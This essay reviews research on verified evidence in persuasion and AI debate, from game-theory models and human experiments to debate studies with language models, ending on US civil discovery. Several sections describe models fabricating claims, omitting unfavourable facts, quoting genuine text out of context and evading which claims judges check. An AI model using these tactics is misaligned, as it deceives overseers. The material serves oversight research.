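In the examples so far, one document settles the question. More often, a judge has time to check only part of what an advocate claims. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, calculate how useful a single check can be. In one of their examples, an employer is considering an applicant who has had two previous jobs. The employer wants to hire the applicant if their average performance in those jobs was good enough, but has time to interview only one previous employer properly. The applicant knows how both jobs went and wants to be hired regardless.

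Suppose the two performances, *x* and *y*, are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The request is justified if *x* + *y* ≥ 1. Each possible applicant is a point in a unit square, where areas are probabilities and the diagonal *x* + *y* = 1 separates the justified half from the unjustified half.

If the employer can't check anything, every applicant will claim to be excellent. Whether the employer accepts or rejects them all, the decision is wrong half the time.

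If the employer can now interview the first previous employer, it can ignore everything the applicant says and hire if *x* is at least 1/2. This rule wrongly hires applicants whose *x* is at least 1/2 but whose total is below 1, and wrongly rejects those whose *x* is below 1/2 but whose total is above 1. Each group occupies a triangle with an area of 1/8, so the error falls to 1/4.

The employer can do better by letting the applicant choose which job to discuss. The rule becomes "show me one job in which you scored at least *c*", with *c* no lower than 1/2. It makes two kinds of mistake:

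- It rejects justified applicants who have no score as high as *c*. They form a triangle with two sides of length 2*c* − 1 and an area of (2*c* − 1)²/2.
- It accepts unjustified applicants who have one score of at least *c* and a very low one. They form two triangles, each with two sides of length 1 − *c*, and a combined area of (1 − *c*)².

The total error is (2*c* − 1)²/2 + (1 − *c*)². Its slope, 6*c* − 4, is zero at *c* = 2/3, where the error is 1/18 + 1/9 = 1/6. One check, used well, therefore reduces the error from 1/2 to 1/6.

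Setting *c* = 1/2 gives an error of 1/4, no better than ignoring the applicant. So letting the applicant choose the evidence helps only if the employer raises the cutoff to account for that choice. A score of 0.6 would be good if the employer had picked the job at random, but it is weak when the applicant picked the better of two jobs.

No rule can reduce the chance of a mistake below 1/6. Suppose a justified applicant has scores of (0.60, 0.60) and two unjustified applicants have scores of (0.27, 0.60) and (0.60, 0.27). Each unjustified applicant can make the same claim as the justified one and pass a check of the score they have in common. If the employer rejects the claim, the justified applicant is wrongly turned down. If the employer checks one score and accepts anyone whose score matches the claim, one of the unjustified applicants is wrongly accepted. Even if the employer chooses between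 these responses at random, the three applicants' chances of a mistake add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle. They then divide half of the square into non-overlapping groups of three such points and add up the unavoidable mistakes. The total is a third of that half, or 1/6.

Random checks don't help in this example. If the applicant must state both scores and the employer checks one at random, an unjustified applicant can exaggerate one score and go undetected half the time, so the error is 1/4. But random checks help when neither fact is informative on its own. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, a lawyer wants a suspect released because two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one witness. Suppose each testimony can take three forms, all nine combinations are equally likely, and the suspect should go free only if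 the testimonies differ. Learning one testimony doesn't help the judge guess whether the other matches it. The judge should make the lawyer state what both witnesses said and then investigate one at random. An honest lawyer always passes, and a lawyer who invents a contradiction fails half the time. The error is 1/6, compared with 2/9 for the best rule without random checks.

When a listener can check only one of two facts, the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time, whatever the facts are. If a share *d* of requests is justified, a listener who rejects every request is wrong with probability *d*, and one who checks a claim at random is wrong with probability at most (1 − *d*)/2. The smaller of these two probabilities is never more than 1/3.

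In this theory, the listener announces a rule and keeps to it, even if a speaker's message might tempt the listener to depart from it. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that an optimal rule of this kind is credible, meaning that the speaker has a best strategy against which the listener gains nothing by departing from the rule.

### When the speaker picks the facts

In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (2006), Glazer and Rubinstein let the speaker choose which evidence to present, instead of letting the listener choose what to check. For the two scores, the smallest possible error is still 1/6. The listener loses nothing by giving up this choice, as long as the speaker must present genuine evidence and the listener still requires a score of at least 2/3.

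An election among ten voters illustrates the danger of naive listening. Suppose someone who knows how all ten will vote mentions that three of them support candidate A. If the speaker is a friend making conversation, this suggests that A is ahead, because a friend would pick typical voters. The same true statement is weak evidence if the speaker is trying to convince the listener that A will win, because almost any candidate has three supporters to name.

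A listener can also restrict which selections of facts count. Glazer and Rubinstein imagine five facts, each equally likely to support the speaker or not, and a listener who wants to accept if at least three do. The speaker can show only two. A listener who accepts any two supporting facts is wrong whenever exactly two of the five support the speaker, which happens in 10 of the 32 possible cases. A listener could instead number the facts in advance and accept only two neighbouring ones, such as the second and third. This rule wrongly accepts the speaker in the four cases where the only two supporting facts are neighbours, and wrongly rejects the speaker in the one case where the supporting facts are the first, third and fifth. It is therefore wrong in 5 of the 32 cases, half as many as before. The order of the facts has nothing to do with their content, but the rule works because a speaker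 with a weak case is less likely to have the required pair.

Unlike the applicant, an AI debater faces an opponent who may be able to show the other score, and the judge may see more than one check. These results are best read as showing how much a judge can do with very little verification and no second speaker. They also depend on the judge knowing the odds exactly and correctly allowing for the applicant's choice of which score to show, which real people may not do.

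### Experts paid to mislead

Boudreau and McCubbins tested how 324 adults enrolled in undergraduate classes responded to opposed experts. The participants answered maths problems from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each problem had two possible answers, and participants had 60 seconds to choose one. They gained 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for a blank.

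A control group worked alone. In the other groups, the experimenters picked two participants before each problem and showed them the correct answer. One of these "experts" earned 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly, and the other earned the same amount for every listener who answered wrongly. With the usual 11 listeners, each expert could gain or lose $5.50. Everyone knew about this arrangement, but the listeners didn't know which expert was which. Partitions hid the experts, and the experimenters chose new ones for each problem so nobody could build a reputation.

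The experimenters also added further checks. In some conditions, an expert who lied paid a penalty of $15, $5 or $1. In others, the experimenters verified the statements, either always or depending on a die roll, and replaced any false statement with the right answer before the listeners received it. In some of these conditions, experts caught lying also paid a fine. Some experts could exchange reasons in up to three turns each, and the listeners read a transcript.

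The main estimates below are in percentage points. Truthfulness is measured against experts who only competed, and accuracy against participants who worked alone.

| Condition | Change in experts' truthfulness | Change in listeners' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Competition alone | (baseline) | +14* |
| $15 penalty for lying | +44 | +56 |
| $1 penalty for lying | +41 | +51 |
| Verification every time | +22* | +54 |
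| Verification every time, $1 fine | +46 | +58 |
| Verification half the time | +5* | +23 |
| Verification half the time, $1 fine | +41 | +46 |
| Free exchange of reasons | −11* | +44 |

An asterisk marks an estimate whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

Boudreau and McCubbins write in their abstract that competition alone produced enough truth-telling to improve decisions, but in their results section they write that it tends not to help. Their figures fit the second description better, because only one of the four statistical models they used to compare competition with the control group showed a significant improvement.

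Most of the benefit came from problems on which both experts told the truth. Listeners who heard the right answer twice were 37 points more likely to choose it. They seem to have assumed that two experts who agreed must be right, and in this condition both experts lied about the same problem only twice. Under the theory, listeners had no reason to assume this, because an opposed expert should not help them. In most AI debate experiments, the judge can't use this shortcut because the experimenters assign the debaters different answers.

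A $1 fine for lying was small next to the $5.50 an opposed expert could gain, yet it increased truth-telling about as much as a $15 fine. The theory predicted a clear effect only for the $15 fine, which makes lying unprofitable whatever the listeners do. But the experimenters could fine every lie because they had the answer key. Developers who want to use AI debate for questions beyond their own ability don't have an answer key, so they would first need another way to establish that a debater had lied.

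Verification without a fine did not make the experts significantly more truthful, but verifying every statement improved decisions because the experimenters corrected any lies before listeners heard them. When they verified only half the time, listeners did no better than under competition alone, presumably because they couldn't tell which statements the experimenters had checked. Even with every statement verified, listeners got some problems wrong, and after the sessions some participants mentioned boredom, mistakes or curiosity about what would happen if they behaved oddly. In an earlier experiment by Boudreau, participants heard one expert whose statements the experimenters always verified, and they answered only 83% of the problems correctly.

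A court can't silently correct a witness, and the software in Khan and colleagues' debates labels an inaccurate quotation without replacing it. The label gives the judge information that listeners in the experiment's half-verified condition lacked. But the experiment didn't test labels, so it can't show how listeners would have used them.

### Why the reasons helped

The condition in which experts exchanged reasons is the most like an AI debate. The opposed expert always lied and the other always told the truth, so the listeners always faced a disagreement. They were still 44 points more accurate than the control group. They also did better than listeners who heard competing answers without reasons, although one comparison of earnings, for free exchanges, narrowly missed significance.

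Boudreau and McCubbins had predicted no improvement, because an expert can give a reason as easily as an answer. The exception they allowed was that a reason might be clear enough for listeners to verify the answer themselves. Maths problems are well suited to this kind of checking. If an expert says that the sides of a triangle must satisfy a certain equation, the listener can check whether it holds. The experts chose their reasons from a short menu of correct and incorrect ones or wrote their own, so a good reason could save the listener much of the work. This supports the idea behind AI debate for questions that a judge can settle by thinking, but not for a question such as whether a truck came on 27 February, where the judge can't test the two models' reasons in the same way.

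*Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009), a follow-up analysis, used participants' SAT maths scores to separate stronger from weaker listeners. The scores ranged from 450, near the bottom quarter, to a perfect 800. With competition alone, weaker listeners consistently made worse decisions than stronger ones. Penalties, verification and exchanged reasons each closed this gap.

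The gap between easy and hard problems was harder to close. Some of the penalties and verification conditions closed it, but listeners who read the reasons still did significantly worse on hard problems. This is a concern for AI debate, which is meant to help with problems that are hard for the judge. An argument may help a weak judge do as well as a strong one, while both still do worse on the hardest questions. SAT problems are also far easier than the questions developers want AI debate for, and anyone who has the answer can usually explain it in a minute.

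### Who should choose what to check

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tested the theory that a listener loses nothing by letting the speaker choose the evidence. They ran a card game with 192 participants at the University of Nottingham. A sender saw two cards, each numbered from 1 to 9, and sent a message claiming a value for each. The hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11. The receiver saw one of the cards and accepted or rejected the hand. The sender wanted every hand accepted, and the receiver earned a point for each correct decision.

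In half of the sessions the receiver chose which card to look at, and in the other half the sender chose which to reveal. In Glazer and Rubinstein's theory, the best the receiver can do in either version is to accept if and only if the hand contains a card of 7 or more. That rule gives the wrong decision for 15 of the 81 possible hands.

Senders reported fewer than 20% of bad hands truthfully in either version. When they controlled the evidence, they revealed their higher card 96% of the time and usually exaggerated the lower one. Receivers who controlled the evidence were less systematic and looked at the card with the higher claimed value in only 65% of cases. They caught a false claim in 30% of the cases where a sender claimed a good hand, and they almost always rejected the hand when they did.

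Receivers made the right decision 78.2% of the time when they chose the card and 76.7% when the sender did, a difference that was not statistically significant. A receiver who rejected every hand would have been right 56% of the time, so seeing one genuine card improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points, whoever chose it.

The effect of who chose the evidence depended on the hand. Some bad hands contained one strong card, such as an 8 and a 1. Receivers accepted 68% of these when the sender chose the evidence and 44% when the receiver did. Receivers accepted bad hands without a strong card more often when they chose the evidence themselves (23% against 14%), because they often looked at the lower card and a middling value seemed acceptable. So choosing the evidence helped senders most when they had a bad hand with one strong card. An AI debater defending a wrong answer may be in the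 same position if the source text contains one passage that appears to support it.

The receivers could have done better with the information they had. Burdea and colleagues calculated how various strategies would have performed against the senders' actual behaviour. When receivers chose the card, they should have looked at the one with the higher claimed value. They should then have accepted only if the sender claimed a good hand, the claim about that card was true and the card was at least a 7. They would have been right 84.8% of the time. When senders chose, a similar rule would have been right 82.2% of the time. In both versions, receivers lost more by using the evidence badly than they would have gained from choosing which card to see. The strategies are simple enough to include in a judge's instructions, at least where the odds can be calculated as exactly as in a card game.

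### Language models with and without checks

Mahmud and colleagues built a similar game for language models, called MixTalk. A sender model is given the values of 12 or 24 attributes, such as a job applicant's academic record or a used car's service history. It chooses which attributes to make claims about and what values to claim, and adds a short persuasive statement. A receiver model then estimates every attribute. Tools can check half of the attributes, sometimes unreliably, but the receiver has a limited number of checks, and each one reduces its reward. Each claim also reduces the sender's reward. If a fully reliable check contradicts one of its claims, the sender loses its whole reward for persuasion in that round.

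The researchers ran tournaments among five models from 2025: GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Grok-4.1-Fast-Reasoning, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Gemini-3-Flash-Preview. They then had one pair, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver, play under two further sets of rules. Under cheap talk, the receiver had no tools and the sender could claim anything. Under full disclosure, the receiver saw the true value of every attribute the sender chose to disclose.

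The sender's false claims increased sharply under cheap talk. They largely disappeared under full disclosure, but the sender switched to revealing only the attributes that helped it. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under full disclosure, less accurate with partial checking and least accurate under cheap talk. With weaker checks, the receiver also doubted true claims more and assumed worse about whatever the sender had omitted.

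The result is in the direction the theory predicts. Checking what a speaker asserts makes lying less attractive, which leaves omission as the easiest way to mislead. The receiver's improved accuracy suggests that omission did less damage than lying had. However, the comparison rests on a single pair of models, and the cheap-talk version both removed the tools and made claims free. Making claims free may by itself have encouraged the sender to make more of them, including more false ones. The sender was also told to maximise its payoff through persuasion, so the experiment shows what these models will do when rewarded for winning, but not how often they would lie unprompted.

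In the tournaments, Kimi fabricated and exaggerated heavily, which worked well with 12 attributes. With 24, the receivers' limited checks exposed it more often and its results worsened. Grok lied on a comparable scale, but receivers caught it far less often. A debater that learns which kinds of claims a judge tends to check could confine its lies to other kinds, which is one reason to make some checks unpredictable.

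Receivers had to decide how much checking was worth paying for. Grok was the most accurate receiver, but it lost ground to Gemini by spending more on checks. Mahmud and colleagues then gave Grok a spending limit and a summary of how often the most successful receivers had checked each attribute. In the games with 24 attributes, its checking costs fell by almost 19% and its accuracy held up. The models that were best at persuading or receiving tended to be weaker in the other role. Five models are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer shouldn't assume that a model that argues well will also judge well.

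As in the card game, the receiver in MixTalk heard from only one side. It could treat an attribute the sender left out as suspicious, but it had no opponent to supply the missing value.

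## Revealed pixels and verified quotations in debate experiments

MixTalk's receiver had to give up part of its reward for each check. In the first AI debate experiment, in the 2018 proposal, the judge received genuine evidence without giving up anything. Later experiments used stories instead of images, and verified quotations replaced revealed pixels as the evidence.

### Pixels that nobody can fake

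Irving and colleagues ran a debate experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw an image that was hidden from the judge. One named the correct digit and the other named a wrong one. They then took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had seen four or six. A debater could lie about the digit and choose pixels that made the lie look plausible, but could not misreport a pixel.

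The judge was an image classifier that the researchers had trained in advance to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. It scored each debater's digit using the revealed pixels, and the debater whose digit scored higher won. The debaters were search programs that tried thousands of continuations before each move.

| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can change its story | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
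|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Most of the improvement depended on making the liar name a digit at the start, which lets the honest debater pick pixels that rule out that digit. If the liar instead wins whenever the judge guesses wrong, the honest debater has to rule out nine digits with two or three pixels. The figures in the last column also come from a fairly strict test, because the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as lost if any of them succeeded.

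The experiment had no version in which a debater could fake a pixel, so it doesn't measure how much the guarantee of real pixels helped. Some of the gain must also come from replacing random pixels with ones chosen by a player that was given the right answer and the task of leading the judge to it.

Most of the lies that succeeded were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9, was particularly easy. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because their rules let debaters reveal only pixels that contained part of the digit. Most of the strokes in a 5 would also fit an 8, so a liar could support the false claim with genuine pixels. To refute it, the honest debater needed to show a blank pixel where an 8 would have ink, which the rules didn't allow.

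Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, in which the debaters could talk. The hidden image showed a cat or a dog, and each debater could reveal only one pixel per debate. However, a debater can state the colour of any pixel without revealing it. If the statement is false, the opponent can reveal that pixel to expose it, and if they don't, the judge can take the statement as true. In the researchers' example, an honest debater points to the cat's green eye and the liar calls it a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would also be green above and below that spot. They continue until they disagree about one pixel and the honest debater reveals it. The researchers played this game only informally, and found it extremely difficult to lie when the debaters knew how to play.

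### Excerpts helped and arguments did not

By 2022, researchers were testing debate on written stories. Most used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of which are science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The questions are hard for anyone who has only skimmed the story, and few people have read these stories.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers as debaters. Each writer argued for a right or wrong answer in at most 500 characters and attached one to three short excerpts from the story. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the whole story and choose between two answers. Clicking on an excerpt took them to its place in the text.

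Workers did worst with only the story and best with the story and the excerpts. Adding the writers' arguments brought no further improvement. In a later survey, workers who said they had read the excerpts were more accurate than those who hadn't. There was no such difference for the arguments, which a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted.

The writers had not answered each other, which might explain why their arguments didn't help. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a round of counter-arguments, with further excerpts. They also used more careful judges, 16 people who had done well in a trial run and had up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time with only the story and excerpts, 72.8% with arguments added, and 72.2% with counter-arguments as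 well. The other answers were wrong or abstentions. The differences were not statistically significant, so the arguments may have done no harm, but there is no sign they helped.

One question, about an alien ship's main concern, shows why the judges' task was hard. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters. The wrong answer is almost the same, but calls the masters bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the passage in which the ship's machine pleads with a passenger not to get hurt because its masters would be displeased. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters. The other writer objected that the story never mentions bounty hunters. That is a good objection, but no excerpt can prove that something is missing from the rest of the story, just as no inked pixel can prove that a 5 isn't an 8.

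In these two experiments, often described as failures of debate, the judges who saw no arguments still saw excerpts that writers had chosen for each answer. The experiments therefore tested whether arguments add anything once both sides have presented their exhibits and the judge can look up the context. Later experiments compared debate with a single adviser or with no help at all, which are much easier to beat.

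### Hiding the story from the judge

Michael and colleagues gave judges no direct access to the story. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be certified quotation. Certified quotations appeared in yellow so the judge knew they were word for word. A panel beside the transcript listed all the quotations in the order they occurred in the story.

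The judges started with almost no idea which answer was correct. In 91% of debates, they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. They could question the debaters and decide when to stop, though each further round slightly lowered their score. By the end of an average debate, they had seen 3.5% of the story.

The judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues estimate that a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had mistaken answers. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June, and the group of participants changed over those months. They only partially checked for the effects of these changes.

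Judges did worse in consultancies even though they saw more of the story. Human consultants quoted an average of 402 characters of new text per round, compared with 362 for the two debaters together, and consultancies also lasted longer. Michael and colleagues suggest that having an opponent makes a debater's ordinary statements more believable. If one debater misdescribes the story, the other can say so and quote the passage that proves it, so an unchallenged claim is probably true. The one-pixel game works the same way. A consultant has no opponent to challenge false claims, so the judge has to rely on quotations that the consultant chose.

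The researchers also used GPT-4 as the debater and consultant, with human judges. This time debate did not help. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 used its exhibits poorly. As a debater, it quoted 127 characters of new text per round, and 35% of what it quoted repeated an earlier quotation, compared with 3% for people. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 acted as a consultant for the wrong answer, but only 60% of the time when a person did. Comparing debate with consultancy reveals little when the consultant rarely deceives the judges.

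### How software checks a quotation

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, language models did all the debating, and models will invent quotations. The researchers therefore ran every quotation through a simple program:

1. The debater puts tags around a passage that it presents as a quotation.
2. The program changes the passage and the story to lower case and removes the punctuation from both.
3. It searches the story for exactly the same string of words.
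4. If it finds the string, it labels the passage as verified, and otherwise as unverified. It ignores anything outside the tags.
5. The judge reads the labelled transcript, with instructions to trust only verified quotations. Human judges saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow.

The opponent sees the labels as well and can draw attention to a missing or false quotation in the next round.

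A match proves that the words occur in the story, but not how the story uses them. Suppose the hidden text included the sentence "Nobody at the warehouse believes that the parts came on time." A debater who quoted only "the parts came on time" would get a verified label. So would a debater who quoted a character who was lying. Since the program removes punctuation, a debater could also quote the question "The parts came on time?" as a statement, and it would still match.

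A match also doesn't prove that the passage bears on the question, or that the story doesn't contradict it later. The workers in the 2022 experiment could click on an excerpt and read the lines around it, but Khan and colleagues' judges had to rely on the opponent for context. The program can also be too strict. If an honest debater gets one word of a long quotation wrong, the program marks the whole quotation as unverified.

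The pixel game avoided some of these problems because a pixel has no context to leave out and no wording to get wrong. But a judge can't learn much from a few pixels about why a character in a story behaved badly. Written evidence can convey more, though it also gives a debater more ways to mislead the judge with genuine material.

### Results with model and human judges

Khan and colleagues chose questions that every careful reader of the story had answered correctly and most people who skimmed it had not. In their main tests, GPT-4-Turbo played both debaters. It wrote 16 versions of each speech, and another copy of the model, which couldn't see the story, picked the version most likely to persuade a judge. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words in total. The human judges were 21 paid workers, who gave 953 judgements on 47 questions.

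| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | (not tested) | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | (not tested) | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Choosing between two answers without help, a model judge did no better than guessing, while people given only the question did somewhat better. The model judge got 92.5% right when it could read the whole story. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between the model judge's accuracy without help and its accuracy with the full text.

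Khan and colleagues ranked 20 versions of four models in a tournament, then had each version debate a copy of itself. The versions that won more often also led the judge to the right answer more often. In consultancy, however, more persuasive consultants misled the judge more often. The debate result is encouraging for training debaters by rewarding them for winning, although the researchers selected among finished speeches and did not train the models this way.

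The quotation check may be part of the reason. Within each family of models, stronger debaters used more verified quotations, and weaker ones were more likely to invent quotations. If the judge discounts invented quotations, a debater has to find real ones to win, and the side with the right answer usually has better ones available. It doesn't always find them. When human judges got debates wrong, the most common cause was that the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations.

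*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a later experiment with a model trained to win debates. The experiment separates the value of hearing two sides from the value of letting them reply. On questions the researchers classed as hard, judges were right 56.7% of the time with one consultant, 62.0% with two opposing consultants who did not respond to each other, and 65.7% with a debate. On easier questions, the two consultants did about as well as a debate, with 82.2% against 82.5%. Judges were also equally accurate whether debaters spoke once or twice. Much of the benefit of debate in these tasks seems to come from seeing the best material for both answers, and less from rebuttal.

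### Quotations without arguments

Khan and colleagues then tested how much the quotations mattered by removing parts of the debate. GPT-4-Turbo was again the debater, using the best of 16 versions of each speech, and another copy was the judge. The debaters could write arguments without the quotation system in one condition, show only quotations in another, and do both in the third, as in the main experiment. The researchers repeated all three conditions with a consultant in place of the debaters.

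Arguments alone gave the lowest accuracy in both debates and consultancies. Without quotations, an expert defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. Quotations alone gave the highest accuracy, well above quotations with arguments. Adding arguments to genuine quotations therefore helped the wrong side more than the right side, even when an opponent could reply.

Parrish and colleagues had found something similar with people in 2022, when workers did at least as well with excerpts alone as with excerpts and arguments. Their experiments used human writers and judges who could look at the story, while Khan and colleagues used models for both roles and hid the story. Because the designs were so different, the two results together are better evidence than either would be alone.

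Khan and colleagues' experiment does not show that a judge needs only documents. Two opposed models searched a long story for the quotations most likely to win, so each side's selection was itself a kind of argument. The questions also suit quotations unusually well, because the answer is in the text and an intelligent reader can often recognise it after seeing the right lines. The test also used a model as the judge, and people might have got more or less out of the arguments.

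Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiment because they make a debate easier for people to read and closer to how people use language models. The model judges therefore scored 76%, lower than they could have with the quotations alone. The researchers say their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without it, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which its answer was right, and a judge who hadn't read the real story couldn't tell. The researchers expect debaters in other fields to need other kinds of evidence, such as simulations for mathematics and experimental data for physics.

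### Judges that ignored the labels

Marking a quotation as unverified doesn't help if the judge believes it anyway, which Khan and colleagues found was happening with their early instructions to the model judge. They took finished debates on 150 questions and changed the labels but not the words. In some transcripts they marked verified quotations from the debater arguing for the correct answer as unverified, in others they did this to the opposing debater, and in others they removed the tags. The judge's accuracy stayed about the same each time, so it was ignoring the labels.

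The researchers then rewrote the instructions to explain the quotation system in more detail and to remind the judge about it at the stage where it reasons before deciding. When they repeated the test, the judge now discounted quotations marked as unverified, whichever debater they came from. Its accuracy was high when the wrong debater's quotations were marked as unverified and low when the right debater's were.

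The researchers wanted this result, but it also means that the judge believed the label over the words. The right debater's quotations were as genuine as before, and the judge still turned against them. If a debater found a way to control the labels, or a fault in the program affected one side more than the other, the judge would follow the labels to the wrong answer. In this experiment, at least, the program is simple enough for anyone to inspect.

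Even with better instructions, Khan and colleagues report, their model judges sometimes gave weight to unverified quotations despite being told not to, among other remaining biases. Human judges seem to have needed less persuading to rely on the quotations. In a survey during the project, 81% of the 16 who replied said they relied mostly on them.

### Citations that nobody matched to a source

Science-fiction stories make it easy to hide the evidence and check quotations. Outside the laboratory, people judge claims they already have opinions about, and the evidence is spread across sources of very different quality. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate under those conditions, using 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and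 viral aerosols less effectively than surgical masks. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views on COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

Each judge first said whether a claim was true or false. After three rounds of debate between two copies of GPT-4o, or three rounds with one GPT-4o consultant, the judge answered again. Judges could ask questions between rounds. The researchers collected 448 sessions of each kind.

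| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy, all judges | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The models could cite sources, but the judges had no access to the articles, so they could not check the citations and had to rely on what the models wrote. The researchers had given the models a mix of reliable sources and misinformation so that either side of a claim would have something to cite.

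The evidence in the transcripts looked verified, but the instructions don't describe any program that compared the tagged words with the source. The instructions told the models to put their key evidence in a tag much like the one that Khan and colleagues' program used for verified quotations, and to add a web address, but the models applied the tag themselves. One version told them to put the point in their own words and tag five to ten of those words, so a program looking for exact matches couldn't have verified them. In some tests with model judges, the instructions told the judge to count evidence as verified if it came with a web address. The judge couldn't check the source, much like a jury that hears a witness swear that a document exists but can't see the document.

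Many of the source texts began as short extracts from search results, which GPT-4o expanded so that the debaters had enough to cite. The researchers took care to keep these expansions accurate, but even a program that matched every word could have confirmed only that a quotation came from the expanded text, not that it came from the original article.

Citations can badly mislead judges when nobody checks or contests them, as the consultancies show. In 140 sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. The judge was still right afterwards in only 49.3% of these sessions. Debate protected judges better. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

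Debate helped here without any verified evidence, which seems to count against Khan and colleagues' view that the judge needs it. But the judges' prior knowledge was importantly different. These judges had lived through the pandemic and were right more than 60% of the time before they read anything, so they could compare each debater's claims with what they already knew. A judge who has never read a story has no such knowledge of it. The gain was also modest, at about seven percentage points. The gains with stories were larger, but the difference can't be attributed to verification, because the questions, judges and models also differed.

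The comparison with consultancy is also weakened because the debate judges were more practised and probably more careful. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The two groups' answers before any help were about equally accurate, so the selection may not explain much of the difference between debate and consultancy, but it could explain some.

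In two experiments from October 2026, the judge also has to rely largely on the debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the main instructions tell debaters to reason logically, use persuasive rhetoric and attack the opponent's arguments, with winning as "the primary objective". They don't mention quotations or any way of verifying a statement. That experiment's mixed results for model judges come from debates run this way.

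*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes a debate that is closer to a trial. Two models with the same fixed pool of evidence argue over which of two suspects in a story is guilty, before a judge who hasn't read it. In the first two of six turns, each presents facts that the researchers selected in advance as favourable to its side, without yet accusing anyone. The models then argue about what the evidence means, and may not introduce new evidence in their rebuttals. The researchers tell both models not to make up facts, but this is a much weaker safeguard than a program that searches the text. If a model disobeys, the judge depends on the opponent to notice and object, and then must decide which model to believe.

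## Compelled disclosure in court and selected evidence in debate

The quotation software in Khan and colleagues' debates detects passages that a debater has invented, but not ones left out. Similarly, confirming that a document is genuine doesn't show a court what a party has withheld. In the machine-parts case, the buyer would rather not mention its gate log, but the seller can obtain it through compelled disclosure. An AI debater usually has no right to compel disclosure, and whether that matters depends on what evidence its opponent already has.

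### From demand to sanction in a civil case

Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires each side in a US federal civil case to hand over some material early, without waiting for a request. This covers documents that a party "may use to support its claims or defenses", according to the text in the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*. The buyer doesn't plan to use the gate log, so this duty doesn't cover the log.

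The seller therefore has to ask. Rule 34 lets the seller's lawyer request a category of material, such as all records of vehicles entering the warehouse between 20 February and 5 March, as long as the request describes it reasonably precisely. The lawyer doesn't need to know that a log exists. A request can cover anything relevant to either side's case, even if it wouldn't be admissible at trial, provided that no privilege protects it and the effort is proportionate to what is at stake. The seller can also ask to inspect the gate and test its clock, and a separate rule covers outsiders such as the haulage company.

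The buyer normally has 30 days to respond. The buyer's own side searches the files and decides what is relevant, an obvious weakness that several rules are meant to limit. The buyer must give reasons for any objection and state whether it is withholding anything on that basis. If it claims a privilege, it must describe the withheld document well enough for the seller to contest the claim. A lawyer must sign the response, and the court must impose a sanction if the lawyer improperly certifies it without substantial justification. A party that later learns its answer was materially incomplete must correct it.

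If the buyer produces nothing, or gives an evasive answer, the seller's lawyer must try to resolve the matter directly before asking the judge for an order. The judge is the first neutral person to decide what is relevant. The side that loses this argument usually pays the other's costs. If the buyer disobeys the order, the judge can treat it as established that the truck came on 27 February, forbid the buyer to argue otherwise, or give judgment for the seller outright.

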